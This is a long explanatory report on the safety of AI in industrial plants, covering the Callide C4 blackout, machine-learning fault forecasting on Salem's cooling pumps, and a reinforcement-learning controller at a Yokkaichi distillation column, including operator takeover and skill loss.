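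CS Energy has since changed its equipment so that a battery stays connected throughout any switching. Its *Unit C4 incident technical findings and learnings* (2024) explains that the arc flap protection no longer trips on a brief dip in the DC voltage. The company also altered the changeover switch so that the protection systems draw on different batteries, and planned an additional battery and charger for the station before C4 returned to service. It reviewed and improved the DC supplies at Kogan Creek, another of its power stations.

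CS Energy hired more operators and set up a process safety team and a group of principal engineers. CS Energy's *Callide Power Station* describes an action plan, published with the final report, that covers completed and ongoing work.

Most of the equipment changes make another blackout less likely but do less to help operators if one happens. ESD News's list of fixes includes neither a display with its own power supply nor a way to disconnect the generator without the unit's DC supply. Preventing another blackout was a reasonable first priority, but the original designers had also thought their design prevented one.

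### What this implies for AI

What follows is inference, since neither investigation was about AI. A forecasting model would probably have given no warning of this accident. Brady Heywood found no evidence that mechanical or metallurgical faults contributed, so a model trained on vibration and bearing temperature would have classified the turbine as healthy at 1:32 and received no data at 1:34.

Buyers may not ask what the software does when data stops arriving. Some software keeps the last value on the screen, and some fills the gap with an estimate from past patterns. Either could have shown normal bearing readings while the bearings melted, which would have been worse than a black screen. An advisory system should show the age of its data and withdraw its advice when the data is too old to support it.

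Running the model on a distant server would not help much. The server would keep its power, but the sensors and the network carrying their readings would still be at the plant. A model fails along with the plant if it depends on any one of the plant's power, network or sensors. CISA's advice to put AI monitoring into the operators' existing displays is sensible on an ordinary day, but it has the same drawback, since those displays were the first thing to fail at Callide.

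A fallback therefore needs to give operators an independent way to see what the plant is doing and an independent way to act. For C4, a small screen with its own battery could have shown the power flow measured at the substation, and a button in the control room could have opened a breaker there over a separate cable. Neither requires AI, and both are probably cheap compared with a turbine. If a plant lets learned software control its equipment, the switch that removes the software from control needs the same independence.

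People seldom use independent equipment, so they may not notice when it stops working. The changeover switch, one such fallback, was already damaged when the crew needed it. An owner therefore has to test such equipment regularly and treat its loss as a reason to postpone risky work.

AI might have been more useful the day before the switching than during the emergency. Software with a map of which equipment depended on which supply, and a current list of broken equipment, could have checked the planned steps and flagged the one that left a running turbine with a single source of DC. An engineer could have done the same check by hand. Either way, the planners would have had enough time to choose the simplest remedy, which was to shut the turbine down before changing its power supply.

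## Predictive maintenance at a nuclear plant: from forecast to repair

The turbine at Callide had no mechanical fault that a forecasting model could have detected. A cooling pump at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey was better suited to forecasting. In April 2020, it showed signs of damage for about three weeks before staff took it out of service and found that one of its main parts had come loose.

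Researchers at the US Department of Energy's Idaho National Laboratory were already working with the plant's owner, PSEG Nuclear, on ways to forecast such failures. *Machine Learning and Economic Models to Enable Risk-Informed Condition Based Maintenance* (Agarwal, Manjunatha and colleagues, 2021) describes models trained on the pump's data to recognise the fault. *Demonstration and Evaluation of Explainable and Trustworthy Predictive Technology for Condition-based Maintenance* (Walker, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes VIPER, software that shows the output of later models to maintenance staff. The models played no part in the April repair, because the researchers trained them afterwards. Staff removed the pump because of its high vibration.

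### Twelve pumps on the Delaware

Salem has two reactors, each with six pumps that push river water through the condensers, where it cools the steam leaving the turbine. The pumps have no safety role, but a failure can force a unit to reduce power or shut down. That made them a sensible place to try new software, but it also means the results are of little use for judging such software on equipment where a wrong forecast could hurt someone.

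The plant's computers recorded the motor's temperature and current and the water temperature before and after the condenser. Staff logged the pressure at each pump's inlet by hand every 12 hours. The project added 60 wireless vibration sensors attached with magnets, three on each pump motor and the rest on valves. Each sensor recorded for 3.2 seconds at a time, taking 512 readings a second.

Vibration is useful because each part of the pump produces it at a different frequency. The motor turns about five times a second, so it produces vibration at about 5 cycles per second. The pump's four moving vanes produce vibration at about 20 cycles per second, and the six fixed vanes in its diffuser, a ring that guides the water as it leaves, produce vibration at about 30. Stronger vibration at 30 cycles per second therefore suggests that the diffuser is the source.

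In the data from 2009 to 2020, the most common fault was waterbox fouling, in which grass, debris or marine life from the river blocks the flow. Other faults, including worn-out bearings, misaligned shafts, low oil and damp motor windings, were infrequent, and some happened only once. Engineers at the plant and at PSEG's monitoring centre had diagnosed all of them from experience and alarm limits.

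The diffuser failure of April 2020 was the first of its kind there. There were early signs from 1 to 9 April, and the vibration climbed from 10 April. Staff stopped the pump on 21 April and had it running again a week later. The diffuser had separated completely from the casing around the propeller. Several bolts were missing, several studs had sheared, and a plate meant to direct the flow had come off and was facing the wrong way.

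### From readings to a forecast

The simplest kind of model learns only what normal running looks like. Walker and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a set of readings into fewer numbers and then tries to rebuild the originals. For *n* readings, the error is

error = (1/*n*) × Σ (actual reading − rebuilt reading)²

The researchers trained the autoencoder only on healthy data, so it should reconstruct healthy readings more accurately than abnormal ones. They set the alarm threshold at the largest error found in the healthy data. This ensures no false alarms on that data, but a fault that produces a smaller error goes undetected. The autoencoder was moderately successful at detecting waterbox fouling but did not detect the diffuser fault at all.

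A classifier can identify the type of fault, but it needs labelled examples of each type. Agarwal and colleagues tried a support vector machine and XGBoost. A support vector machine finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between healthy and faulty examples. XGBoost adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each built to reduce the errors left by the previous trees.

VIPER runs three classifiers and takes the majority answer. In four test cases, the majority was right three times. In the other, two models missed a fouled waterbox and outvoted the neural network, which had identified it with high confidence. Choosing the most confident model would have given the right answer every time, but a model can be confident and wrong, and four cases are far too few to decide between the two rules.

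The third kind of forecast estimates remaining useful life, the time until the machine stops doing its job. Suppose a bearing's vibration is 4 millimetres per second, engineers expect failure at 7, and the vibration is growing by 0.1 a day. At that rate, the bearing has 30 days left. But if the data fit any growth rate between 0.06 and 0.2 a day, it could have between 15 and 50 days left, and the forecast should give that range.

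In 2024, VIPER did not yet estimate time to failure. It named a fault with a probability and, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *VIPER*, forecast individual readings using ARIMA, a standard statistical method. Turning a projected temperature into a failure date requires knowing the temperature at which the pump fails, which nobody knows for a fault that has happened only once. Some PSEG employees who saw VIPER asked for a time to failure anyway, understandably, because they can't schedule a crew from a probability.

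Some maintenance planners may not want to see how uncertain a forecast is. When Walker and colleagues asked seven people with experience of maintenance whether anything on the display was redundant, four named the shaded cone around the projection, which shows its uncertainty. The researchers recommended a lighter shade of grey. This is weak evidence, because the sample was small and some people may simply have disliked how the cone looked. But a planner who ignores the cone will read "15 to 50 days" as "30 days".

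### One failure and 948 samples

Agarwal and colleagues had 502 samples from the failing pump and 446 from the same pump after its repair. They held back the samples from some days for a final test. They also used cross-validation on the remaining samples, training a model on four-fifths of them and checking it on the other fifth, five times.

| Readings used | Cross-validation, support vector machine | Cross-validation, XGBoost | Final test |
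|---|---|---|---|
| Temperatures and inlet pressure | 98.4% | 95.8% | 100% for both |
| The same, plus motor current | 92.8% | 95.2% | 100% for both |
| The same, plus highest current since the last maintenance | 97.8% | 100% | 100% for both |
| All of these, plus vibration | 98.2% | 99.4% | 96.6% and 100% |

Agarwal and colleagues call their result odd because models normally do worse on new data than on the data used to build them. They suggest that the test days were easy, since the faulty samples came from 19 to 21 April, when the pump was close to its worst. They therefore repeated the test with samples from 1 to 3 April, and both models still scored 100 percent. If that held for other pumps, a model could recognise the fault more than two weeks before staff removed the pump.

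There are good reasons to doubt that it would. Every faulty sample came from before the repair and every healthy one from after it, so a model could score perfectly by learning any difference between April and May. Inlet pressure was one of the most influential readings, and it varies with natural conditions. The highest current since the last maintenance is even more suspect. The repair resets it, so its value is almost enough to identify whether a sample came from before or after the repair.

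The samples were also taken roughly an hour apart, and a pump usually changes little in an hour. Cross-validation picked samples at random, so a model could be tested on a sample taken an hour before or after one it had trained on. The 948 samples contain much less information than samples from 948 separate pumps would, and they cover only one failure. Vibration gives better grounds for confidence, because there is a physical reason for a loose diffuser to shake the machine. Even so, the researchers write that they cannot be sure the healthy and faulty ranges would not overlap in another failure.

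More careful testing cannot solve this problem, because the plant has no second diffuser failure to test on. Good maintenance makes the shortage worse because crews replace parts before they fail. The records therefore contain many hours of healthy operation, some early damage and very few machines that ran until they failed.

One remedy is to use data from another plant. In later work, Idaho National Laboratory added faults from Hope Creek, PSEG's neighbouring nuclear plant, and used federated transfer learning, which shares what models learn at different sites without gathering all the raw data in one place. It also developed a physics-based model of the pump and motor, which can represent faults that have seldom or never occurred. The other plant's data help only as far as its pumps resemble the pump in question, and the physics-based model helps only as far as its equations describe that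 pump accurately.

Software can at least flag a case unlike anything in its training data, so that an engineer knows to question the diagnosis. VIPER includes such a check, but it flagged all four test cases, including a healthy pump, so it could not help an engineer decide which of those diagnoses to question. Walker and colleagues suggest that the imbalance in the training data may have caused this.

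### When the readings change for another reason

The Salem data contained many changes unrelated to the pump's health. The recorded inlet pressure dropped to zero every seven days, which operators knew to be harmless. The temperature difference across the condenser jumped when another pump stopped, because pairs of pumps share an outlet. The tides made the vibration rise and fall about twice a day. One vibration sensor had its two measurement directions swapped. Agarwal and colleagues found these effects and cleaned up most of them, which required knowledge of both the plant and statistics.

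Motor current fell as the diffuser fault became acute. After the repair, it started low and climbed for about a week, so the same values occurred in a broken pump and a newly repaired one. Adding motor current to the support vector machine increased its cross-validation errors from under 2 percent to about 7 percent.

Engineers call this wider problem drift, a change in the machine or its surroundings that makes a model's baseline out of date. Suppose a crew fits new seals to a compressor, which then needs 4 percent less power for the same flow of gas. A model trained before the repair flags the lower power as abnormal and raises an alarm. If the engineers widen its limits to stop the alarm, new wear can raise the power by 4 percent without pushing the reading above the old baseline, so the next fault may go unnoticed.

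Retraining the model on recent data corrects this but can cause the opposite error. If a fault grows slowly enough, a model retrained every month will learn each stage of the damage as normal. It is safer to retrain only on data from a period when someone has examined the machine and found it healthy.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend updating a model at set intervals or when its predictions become poor. Nobody can tell that predictions have become poor unless technicians record what they found after each alert, including when they found nothing. VIPER also shows the plant's operating log alongside the trends, so an engineer can see that a reading changed because somebody switched off a pump.

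### Thirty days of warning

The P-F interval is the time from when a developing fault can first be detected to functional failure, when the machine no longer does its job. For a given fault, its length depends on how the damage grows and how sensitive the measurement is. If a crew measures vibration once a month, it may discover a fault with a 30-day interval on the first day of that interval or the last. Permanent sensors remove most of this delay in detection, which is a strong argument for them even without AI.

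At Salem, the first signs of the diffuser fault appeared at least 20 days before staff stopped the pump on 21 April. The interval may have been longer, because the analysed data begin on 1 April. But the diffuser had come off completely by the time anyone inspected it, so the failure itself may have happened before 21 April.

An invented example shows what happens to such a warning in an ordinary maintenance department.

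| Step | Days used | Days left |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast arrives | 0 | 30 |
| An engineer confirms the fault | 5 | 25 |
| Parts arrive | 14 | 11 |
| The plant reaches a period of low load | 9 | 2 |

The crew stops the machine with two days to spare, having needed 28 of the 30 days available. The margin is about 7 percent of the time required, far below the 100 percent that the NRC's panel recommended for actions during a fire. A single mistake, such as the supplier sending the wrong bearing, would use up the two days.

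The forecast is also uncertain. If the range is 15 to 50 days, the machine could fail on day 15, four days before the parts arrive, so a planner should work from the early end of the range. On the same schedule, if a fault gave only 20 days' warning, as at Salem, the crew would have the right part but no date to install it before the machine failed.

If the next period of low load begins on day 28, the repair happens on day 28, even if the plant orders the parts at once, confirms the fault while they are on the way, and receives them on day 14. To gain any time, even with a more accurate model, a manager has to stop the machine while the plant is busy and accept the lost production, or run it more gently so that the damage grows more slowly.

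A spare part or a backup machine gives the manager more choice, but both cost money before anything has gone wrong. An owner who buys forecasting software to hold fewer spares may spend all of the longer warning period waiting for deliveries.

### Twelve alerts a month

The five days spent confirming a forecast are harder to cut than they may look, because many forecasts are wrong, and many would be wrong even if the model were quite good.

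Suppose a plant has 500 machines and 1 in 200 develops a fault each month. The software detects 90 percent of these faults and raises a false alarm on 2 percent of healthy machines.

| | Machines per month | Alerts per month |
|---|---|---|
| Developing a fault | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| Healthy | 497.5 | 9.95 |
| Total | 500 | 12.2 |

Only about 18 percent of the alerts indicate real faults. This share is called the precision. The recall, or share of faults detected, is 90 percent. Precision is low because healthy machines are so common that the 2 percent of them that trigger false alerts outnumber the faulty machines detected.

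Improving detection would barely raise precision, which would reach only 20 percent even if the software caught every fault. Cutting the false alarm rate from 2 percent to half a percent would raise precision to about 47 percent. But designers usually reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence for an alarm, so the software misses more faults. If recall fell to 70 percent as a result, the plant would miss nine faults a year instead of three.

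A buyer also needs to know what period an error rate covers. If the software wrongly flags 2 percent of healthy machines in each daily test and the errors are independent, about 45 percent of healthy machines will have at least one false alarm in a month. The Salem results are for single samples. With an error rate of 1.6 percent, as in the table's first cross-validation figure, hourly tests on twelve healthy pumps would give about five false alarms a day. The real number would probably be lower, because errors tend to come in clusters and a designer can require several hourly tests in a row to flag a pump before the software raises an alert.

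Checking alerts is still worthwhile. If each check takes a technician eight hours, the plant spends about 98 hours a month on checks, 80 of them on healthy machines. If a check costs $500 and catching a fault early saves $50,000, checking an alert saves about $9,200 on average, 18 times the cost of the check.

For a technician, these figures mean about a one in eight chance that the next ten alerts will all be false. Someone who handles one alert a month could easily go most of a year without finding a fault, and might understandably start skipping alerts. If technicians skip half the alerts at random, the plant catches only 45 percent of its faults, even though the supplier advertises a higher recall for the model.

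Managers can reduce the work of checking each alert. A second look at the data or a five-minute visit with a handheld vibration meter might clear most of the false alarms, and technicians could do the full inspection only for the alerts that remain. Managers can also tell technicians in advance that four out of five alerts will be false, so that they don't take a run of false alarms as evidence that the software is broken.

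### Whether explanations expose a wrong forecast

A technician with twelve alerts and time to check six would benefit from a way to tell which are wrong. Researchers have proposed that the software should explain its alerts. *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (2024), a survey, argues that people need to trust these systems as they spread to more dangerous uses, and that explanations can increase that trust. Increasing trust is a different aim from catching errors, and more trust in a wrong forecast does harm.

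VIPER's explanations come partly from LIME, which estimates how much each reading contributed to a model's answer by making small changes to the readings and recording how the answer changes. In one test case, two models diagnosed a diffuser fault and the third a fouled waterbox. LIME showed that one of the models that diagnosed a diffuser fault relied heavily on a motor bearing's temperature being between about 32.5 and 42 °C. A plot of past data explained why, since the recorded diffuser faults lay in that range, between the usual temperatures for healthy and fouled pumps.

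The diagnosis was correct, but an engineer who knows pumps could reasonably object to the explanation because the plant had very few diffuser samples, and the bearing's temperature may have depended more on the weather on those days than on the diffuser. An explanation is most useful when it gives an expert something to object to. A less experienced reader might take the same range as confirmation.

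Most of the seven participants in Walker and colleagues' second study said they relied on the table of each reading's importance to verify the diagnosis, as the designers had intended. The table describes how the model reached its diagnosis, so it can reveal a bad method, but it adds no new evidence about the pump. A hand-logged pressure that the model did not use would be a better check.

Participants in the study rated VIPER's ease of use at 5.2 out of 7 on average, and all but one could correctly state the diagnosis on the screen. They worked remotely while a researcher operated the software for them. These results don't show whether they would have caught a wrong diagnosis.

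VIPER can also explain its screens in plain language, using models that process text and images. In one sample answer, a model wrongly expanded "DT", the temperature difference across the condenser, as "Digital Thermometer". It also named two different readings as the most important sign of an unhealthy pump. Someone who needs the screen explained is unlikely to notice either mistake.

More recent work has begun to separate trust from accuracy but has not settled the question. Cummins (2026), in *The impacts of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) on predictive maintenance Tasks*, ran a simulation in which participants reported their confidence and satisfaction after fixing each fault. Those ratings alone cannot show whether explanations exposed wrong forecasts. *Application of signal detection theory in evaluating trust* (2025) proposes a better measure for nuclear staff who use language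 models. Signal detection theory measures how well a person can tell right answers from wrong ones separately from their general tendency to accept answers.

An invented example shows why the distinction matters. Engineers review 100 diagnoses, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnoses accepted | 64 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong diagnoses accepted | 8 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
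| All diagnoses accepted | 72 | 92 |
| Correct decisions | 76 | 80 |

With explanations, the engineers accept more diagnoses and make more correct decisions overall, but they catch only four of the wrong diagnoses instead of twelve. The explanations would still look successful in a study that measured only trust or total accuracy. Whether they are an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong diagnosis can do, and at a plant with dangerous machinery, the missed errors could easily outweigh the gain in correct decisions.

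PSEG's staff suggested a promising experiment, which the researchers had also considered, in which engineers would enter their own diagnosis before seeing the software's. Walker and colleagues expect trust to grow as the engineers and the software agree more often. Disagreements would be more informative, because at least one side must be wrong and a technician can find out which. To test explanations fairly, the researchers would also have to insert some wrong diagnoses and count how many the engineers reject with and without explanations. Until someone does this with working maintenance staff, the claim that explanations help people catch wrong forecasts is plausible but unproven.

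### Using a healthy forecast to postpone an inspection

Staff can discover a false alarm when they check the machine. But if the software rates a failing machine as healthy, they have no reason to check it. The risk of missing the fault grows when a manager cancels an inspection because of the rating.

Saving on inspections is one of the main reasons to buy the software. Agarwal and colleagues aim to reduce maintenance work by servicing machines when their condition calls for it instead of on a fixed schedule. In their economic model, the cost of introducing the system lowers the expected hourly profit by 0.29 percent. The owner recovers that cost only if pumps fail less often or need less work.

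In the example of 500 machines, the software rates about 488 as healthy each month. On average, 0.25 of those machines have a developing fault, or about 1 in 2,000, compared with 1 in 200 before the software was consulted. This tenfold reduction in risk is a reasonable basis for inspecting them less often.

It applies only to faults the software can detect. Salem's autoencoder would have rated the pump with the loose diffuser as healthy throughout, and postponing an inspection on that basis would have been a mistake. Inspections also find things nobody was looking for. Walker and colleagues warn that when sensors replace an operator's rounds, the plant loses the chance that someone will notice a leaking pipe on the way to the pump.

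A healthy rating is also valid only for a limited time. If a fault takes 30 days to grow from first sign to failure, today's rating covers about the next month. A manager who uses it to postpone an inspection by six months is relying on further ratings throughout that period, on the sensors that supply their data, and on nobody altering the machine. The postponement should end if the data stop or if a repair changes the readings.

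The plant will also find it hard to learn how many faults its software misses. Suppose that each month the owner keeps inspecting 50 randomly chosen machines that the software rated healthy, and that a missed fault causes a machine to fail after about a month. The inspectors would find one missed fault about every three years. Over the same period, about eight other machines rated healthy would break down.

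## A chemical plant controlled by a learned controller

At a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, a learned controller has moved two valves on a distillation column since January 2022 without anyone approving each move. The models at Salem, by contrast, could only provide information about a pump. JSR owned the Yokkaichi plant until April 2022, when it sold the business to the ENEOS group, and the plant's owner is now called ENEOS Materials. Yokogawa, which makes industrial control systems, supplied the controller and developed its algorithm with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology.

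Nearly everything public about the controller's performance comes from these companies. Yokogawa (2022) and Yokogawa (2023) are joint announcements with the plant's owner. Yokogawa also sponsored Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which reports a 2026 talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials. A consultancy, IoT Analytics, searched public sources to support the claim that no other plant had formally adopted such a controller, but that is not evidence of how well the controller works. There appears to be no published independent evaluation.

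### Two valves, every fifteen minutes

The column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. The liquid level has to stay steady or the product becomes less pure. The column's heat comes partly from steam, which costs money, and partly from other processes' waste heat, which varies. Rain or a cold night also disturbs the column. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to hold the level while using as much waste heat as possible.

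Most controllers in a basic control system use a method called PID:

valve signal = P × error + I × accumulated error + D × rate of change of error

The error is the gap between the measured value and its target, and engineers choose the numbers P, I and D. The formula works well for one valve and one target, but Yokkaichi had two valves and conflicting aims, and the formula has no term for the cost of steam. Many plants add advanced process control, which uses a mathematical model of the process to adjust the targets of several PID controllers together. Yokogawa says that this method works poorly with rapid vaporisation and large changes in the raw material. Yokogawa has an interest in saying so because it sells an alternative, but the plant's staff also say, in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, that they had tried both methods on these valves without success.

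Manual control of this kind is common. AIChE's *AI Enables Industrial Autonomous Operations* repeats an estimate by unnamed experts that up to 30 percent of control loops run in manual mode.

An adjustment every 15 minutes comes to about 35,000 a year. *スマート保安事例集*, a casebook from a subsidy programme of Japan's economy ministry, gives an expected saving of about 70 person-days a year from the controller. With eight-hour days, that is roughly a minute per adjustment. The controller therefore removed a frequent interruption rather than anyone's job, but that interruption had also given operators a reason to look closely at the column four times an hour.

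### Thirty trials in a simulator

The algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), is a form of reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a score called a reward, and adjusts its rule for acting to collect more reward over time. Experimenting like this on a working column would be unacceptable, so the engineers built a simulator from the plant's design and operating data. According to Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an article by a Yokogawa vice president, FKDPP needed about 30 trials to learn its rule.

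Takamitsu Matsubara, the Nara professor who worked on the algorithm, calls the design of the reward the key to reinforcement learning. An invented reward shows why:

reward = −(level error ÷ 5)² − 0.1 × steam

The level error is in percent and the steam is in tonnes an hour.

| Choice | Level error | Steam | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the level exactly | 0 | 8 | −0.80 |
| Let it drift a little | 2 | 5 | −0.66 |
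| Let it drift further | 5 | 4 | −1.40 |

The controller would let the level drift by 2 percent even if this left the valves in positions that made it hard for an operator to take over, because the reward does not include ease of takeover. A designer could add a term for this, but would first have to define ease of takeover.

The companies then checked the trained controller against past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong, and against live data. Past data can show whether the controller's proposals look sensible, but not what they would have done to the column, because the records contain only the results of the operators' actions. The companies also asked whether veteran operators were satisfied with the controller's instructions. According to Sakura, the engineers went back to training the controller if they could not easily explain its behaviour or if its energy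 benefit was unclear.

### From advice to closed loop

For the next six months, the controller only made recommendations. The operator judged each one and decided what to do, according to a case summary published by FDMA, Japan's fire and disaster management agency. Operators typed the valve settings they accepted into the control system by hand. Sakura says this long review reduced the risk and helped them understand and trust the controller.

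At one recommendation every 15 minutes, operators would have seen about 17,500 of them. They presumably rejected the ones they disliked, so no one saw how the column would have responded to those. If they rejected 2 percent, the engineers had about 350 disagreements to replay in the simulator, which were probably more informative than the 17,000 or so recommendations the operators accepted. An advisory trial also tests a slower system than the final one, because a person who enters settings four times an hour adds a delay. A controller that is stable with that delay may behave differently when the software acts directly.

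The companies handed control to the AI on 17 January 2022. Success required at least 30 days of uninterrupted AI control, and the trial ran for 35, until the plant stopped for planned maintenance. They report that operators never took over manually and that all products met their specifications. The controller then ran for most of a year, through outside temperatures that varied by about 40°C, before it was formally adopted in March 2023. Sakura reported in 2026 that it had been in service for more than four years without problems related to the model.

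If operators take over at random and at a constant average rate, 35 days without a takeover is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with an average of one every 12 days. Four years without one would rule out takeovers happening, on average, more often than about once every 16 months. However, a record free of "model-related problems" may not mean that no operator ever took over. Britain's safety regulator lets an owner claim no better than one failure in about eleven years for an ordinary control system, and demonstrating that rate by experience alone would take some 34 failure-free years. Even with a very good record, the plant therefore still depends on its other protections.

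Yokogawa's main figure is a 40 percent reduction in steam use. According to a footnote in its announcement, the baseline is the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level under manual control, so the figure does not apply to the whole plant. It also doesn't show how much steam a better conventional controller could have saved.

The companies' accounts differ on what happened after the first maintenance shutdown. The 2023 announcement says the same model could remain in use even though the plant had been modified. *Smart control, real impact* (Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues, 2025), written by employees of Yokogawa and a subsidiary, also says the model resumed without retraining. But Yokogawa's account of the project, published with the staff interviews, describes a new, more stable version that started in April 2022. Both descriptions could be true if the old version would still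 have worked and the engineers chose to improve it. If they had to change it, there is less evidence that the controller tolerates changes to the equipment.

Donepudi and colleagues also liken the controller to an engineer who is "constantly learning". But the plant's staff describe distinct versions, and say they can return to the current one if a new one fails. Using distinct versions is safer, because a controller that kept changing its own rule would soon differ from the one the engineers had checked.

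### Limits and the stop button

The controller moved only those two valves, and according to Sakura, "the AI model was never the only safety barrier." Rule-based limits constrained the controller, and the plant's alarms, interlocks (which block an action unless certain conditions are met) and emergency shutdown kept working independently.

Operators of such a controller have four options.

| Action | Effect | Weakness |
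|---|---|---|
| Narrow its range | It can move each valve only so far | Two permitted positions can still be a bad combination |
| Switch it off | The valves typically stay where they are | Someone must decide where they go next |
| Hand over to conventional control | PID controllers take the valves | At Yokkaichi, they had not coped with this job |
| Take over by hand | The operator sets both valves | It requires recent practice |

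The plant's staff said they had no worries about the trial, because they could stop the AI and go back to the normal control system. But on this column, normal control meant an operator adjusting the valves every 15 minutes. That is less reassuring than the fallback on the compressor described earlier, where a PID controller could hold the pressure after someone switched off the AI.

Some operators also seem to have doubted that they were allowed to use the stop button. One staff member recalled in Yokogawa's interviews that operators called his mobile phone several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI. They were nervous because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The companies report no takeover, so the AI evidently stayed on each time, and that may well have been right. But the trial needed 30 unbroken days, so everyone had a reason to leave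 the AI running, and an operator who has to ask permission at night loses minutes. It would be better to let any operator stop the controller at any time and explain afterwards.

Operators' decisions would be easier if the controller warned them when conditions fell outside its training. FDMA's summaries include another closed-loop project, by the refiner ENEOS Corporation and the AI company Preferred Networks, which requires the software to report "this is an unknown field" in such conditions. The project also limits how often the software may wrongly class unfamiliar conditions as familiar. The summary for the Yokkaichi controller, written while the controller was still advisory, lists a limit on its output but no such warning. However, according to the ministry's casebook, Yokogawa and JSR built a separate AI system to monitor the process state and envisaged running another alongside the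 controller to judge its effect in real time.

### A handover at three in the morning

In an invented example, the column's target level is 50 percent. Heavy rain cools the column while the supply of waste heat drops, and the controller cannot keep up. The level falls by half a percentage point a minute. An alarm sounds at 45 percent, and the safety instrumented system will stop the column at 35.

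1. The operator, who is busy with another unit, hears the alarm and opens the column's display.
2. The operator checks whether the level is real by comparing the flows in and out. If the level sensor is wrong, the AI has been acting on a false reading, and a person who trusts the same reading will repeat its mistake.
3. The operator stops the AI. The valves stay at 62 and 18 percent open, a combination nobody on the shift has ever used. The AI may have been partway through a manoeuvre and about to reverse one of them.
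4. The operator decides where the valves should be. The plant's last records of hand-set positions may be years old.
5. The operator moves one valve, waits for the level to respond, and moves the other. Someone out of practice tends to move them too far and then has to correct the swing.
6. Once the level is steady, the operator goes on adjusting the valves every 15 minutes until someone decides that the AI can have them back, which could take days.

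The level would take 20 minutes to fall from 45 to 35 percent. If a valve needs four minutes to have its effect, the operator has 16 minutes to act.

| | Last ran it by hand a week ago | Last ran it by hand four years ago |
|---|---|---|
| Open the display and check the level | 2 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Stop the AI and choose valve positions | 2 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Set the valves and correct them | 4 minutes | 10 minutes |
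| Time required | 8 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Time margin | 100% | −20% |

The second operator would fail. A card by the screen listing a safe pair of valve positions for each production rate might cut the second step to two minutes and the third to six, raising the margin to 33 percent. An earlier alarm would also help, but not by much. The Yokkaichi controller works within 5 percent of its target level, so an alarm at 47 percent on a column like this would keep sounding during normal operation.

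If the operator fails, the column shuts down automatically. The owner loses production, and the shutdown may disturb other units, as happened at Milford Haven when the refinery stopped its crude unit. That is expensive, but much better than a pipe breaking.

### The ordinary day and the bad night

The argument for closed-loop control is strong during normal operation. A person adjusts one valve at a time, four times an hour, and Chemical Processing reports that the results varied with the operator's expertise. Software can move both valves together as often as necessary. It is also unaffected by fatigue, while manual control is likely to be at its worst at 3 a.m.

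Bainbridge's argument against it is that people keep only the rare and difficult takeovers and lose the practice that would prepare them. Operators at Yokkaichi lost a lot of practice. If five crews shared the work, each would have made about 7,000 adjustments a year by hand. With the controller in service, an operator who joined in 2022 may never have run the column by hand for a whole shift.

It is harder to say how much skill operators have lost. In the casebook, Kansai Electric, a power company that was automating its inspection rounds, reported that efficiency and quality had improved overall. But its response to accidents still relied on the know-how of veterans, and it feared that technical ability would decline as routine work became automatic. It had started adding the finer points of each job to its manuals, alongside the steps. The Yokkaichi staff were more optimistic and said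 that people could gain know-how by watching the AI make valve moves that no human would think of. Both are opinions from companies with projects to promote, and neither is backed by a test of anyone's skill. Both could also be true, since someone can learn a new idea by watching and still be bad at operating the valves.

Stopping the controller is of little use if nobody at the plant can run the column afterwards, and retirements make that more likely. According to the casebook, 44 percent of plant companies' employees were 45 or older and would begin to reach retirement age in 2030. Masataka Masutani, who heads production technology at ENEOS Materials, cited retirements as one of the pressures on the industry when the company adopted the controller. Retirements are therefore one reason to automate, but they also remove the skills operators need to take over from the controller.

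Checking the next controller also depends on experienced operators. Veterans helped to judge whether FKDPP's instructions made sense. The plant's staff would like to use the same technology on their polymerisation process, which they expect to be difficult. If they do so in the 2030s, many of the people judging it will have learned the job by watching software. Each decision to automate a control loop may be sensible by itself, but there may be nobody responsible for tracking how many loops an operator can still run by hand.

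Operators could practice regularly with little loss of the steam saving. If each of five crews ran the column by hand for one eight-hour shift a month, the controller would be off for about 5.5 percent of the time. The steam saving would fall from Yokogawa's figure of 40 percent to about 38 percent, provided that the product stayed within specification. However, managers would schedule these shifts for calm weather, so the shifts would prepare operators poorly for storms.

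Operators could practise handling difficult conditions in the simulator that trained the AI. An instructor could make the AI fail at a bad moment and time the operator's recovery. But if the simulator misrepresents how the column behaves in some unusual condition, the AI will have learned the same mistake, and operators would practise the wrong response to the situation in which they were most likely to be needed.

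On balance, closing this loop looks like a good decision, mainly because the column can shut itself down safely if both the AI and the operator fail. The decision would be much harder if the process couldn't be stopped quickly and safely, or if the shutdown system relied on the same sensors as the controller.

### When the operator is onshore

Someone at Yokkaichi can walk to the column, but the nearest person may be hours away at Yggdrasil, a group of oil and gas fields in the Norwegian North Sea. Aker BP, which is developing the fields, intends to run them from a control room in Stavanger, and some of the platforms will normally have nobody on board. This is still a plan, with production due to start in 2027, whereas the Yokkaichi controller is in daily use.

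Remote operation and learned control are likely to arrive together, because an owner who wants fewer people offshore has more reason to automate the work they did. Yokogawa's vice president names offshore oil fields as a place where demand for remote autonomous operation is growing. Either is still possible without the other, since an operator in Stavanger could adjust every valve personally and a learned controller could run a fully staffed plant.

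Distance mostly affects jobs that people must do by hand. Suppose a valve sticks and a drum on an empty platform will overfill in four hours. Gathering a crew and flying out takes two and a half hours, and freeing the valve takes 45 minutes. That leaves 45 minutes to spare, a margin of 23 percent over the time needed. If fog delayed the helicopter by an hour, the crew wouldn't free the valve in time. The platform's designers therefore can't count on a visit to prevent an accident. The operator must be able to stop the flow from shore, and equipment on the platform must stop it automatically if the link to shore fails. Otherwise the operator could be left unable to see or control the equipment, much like the staff at Callide.

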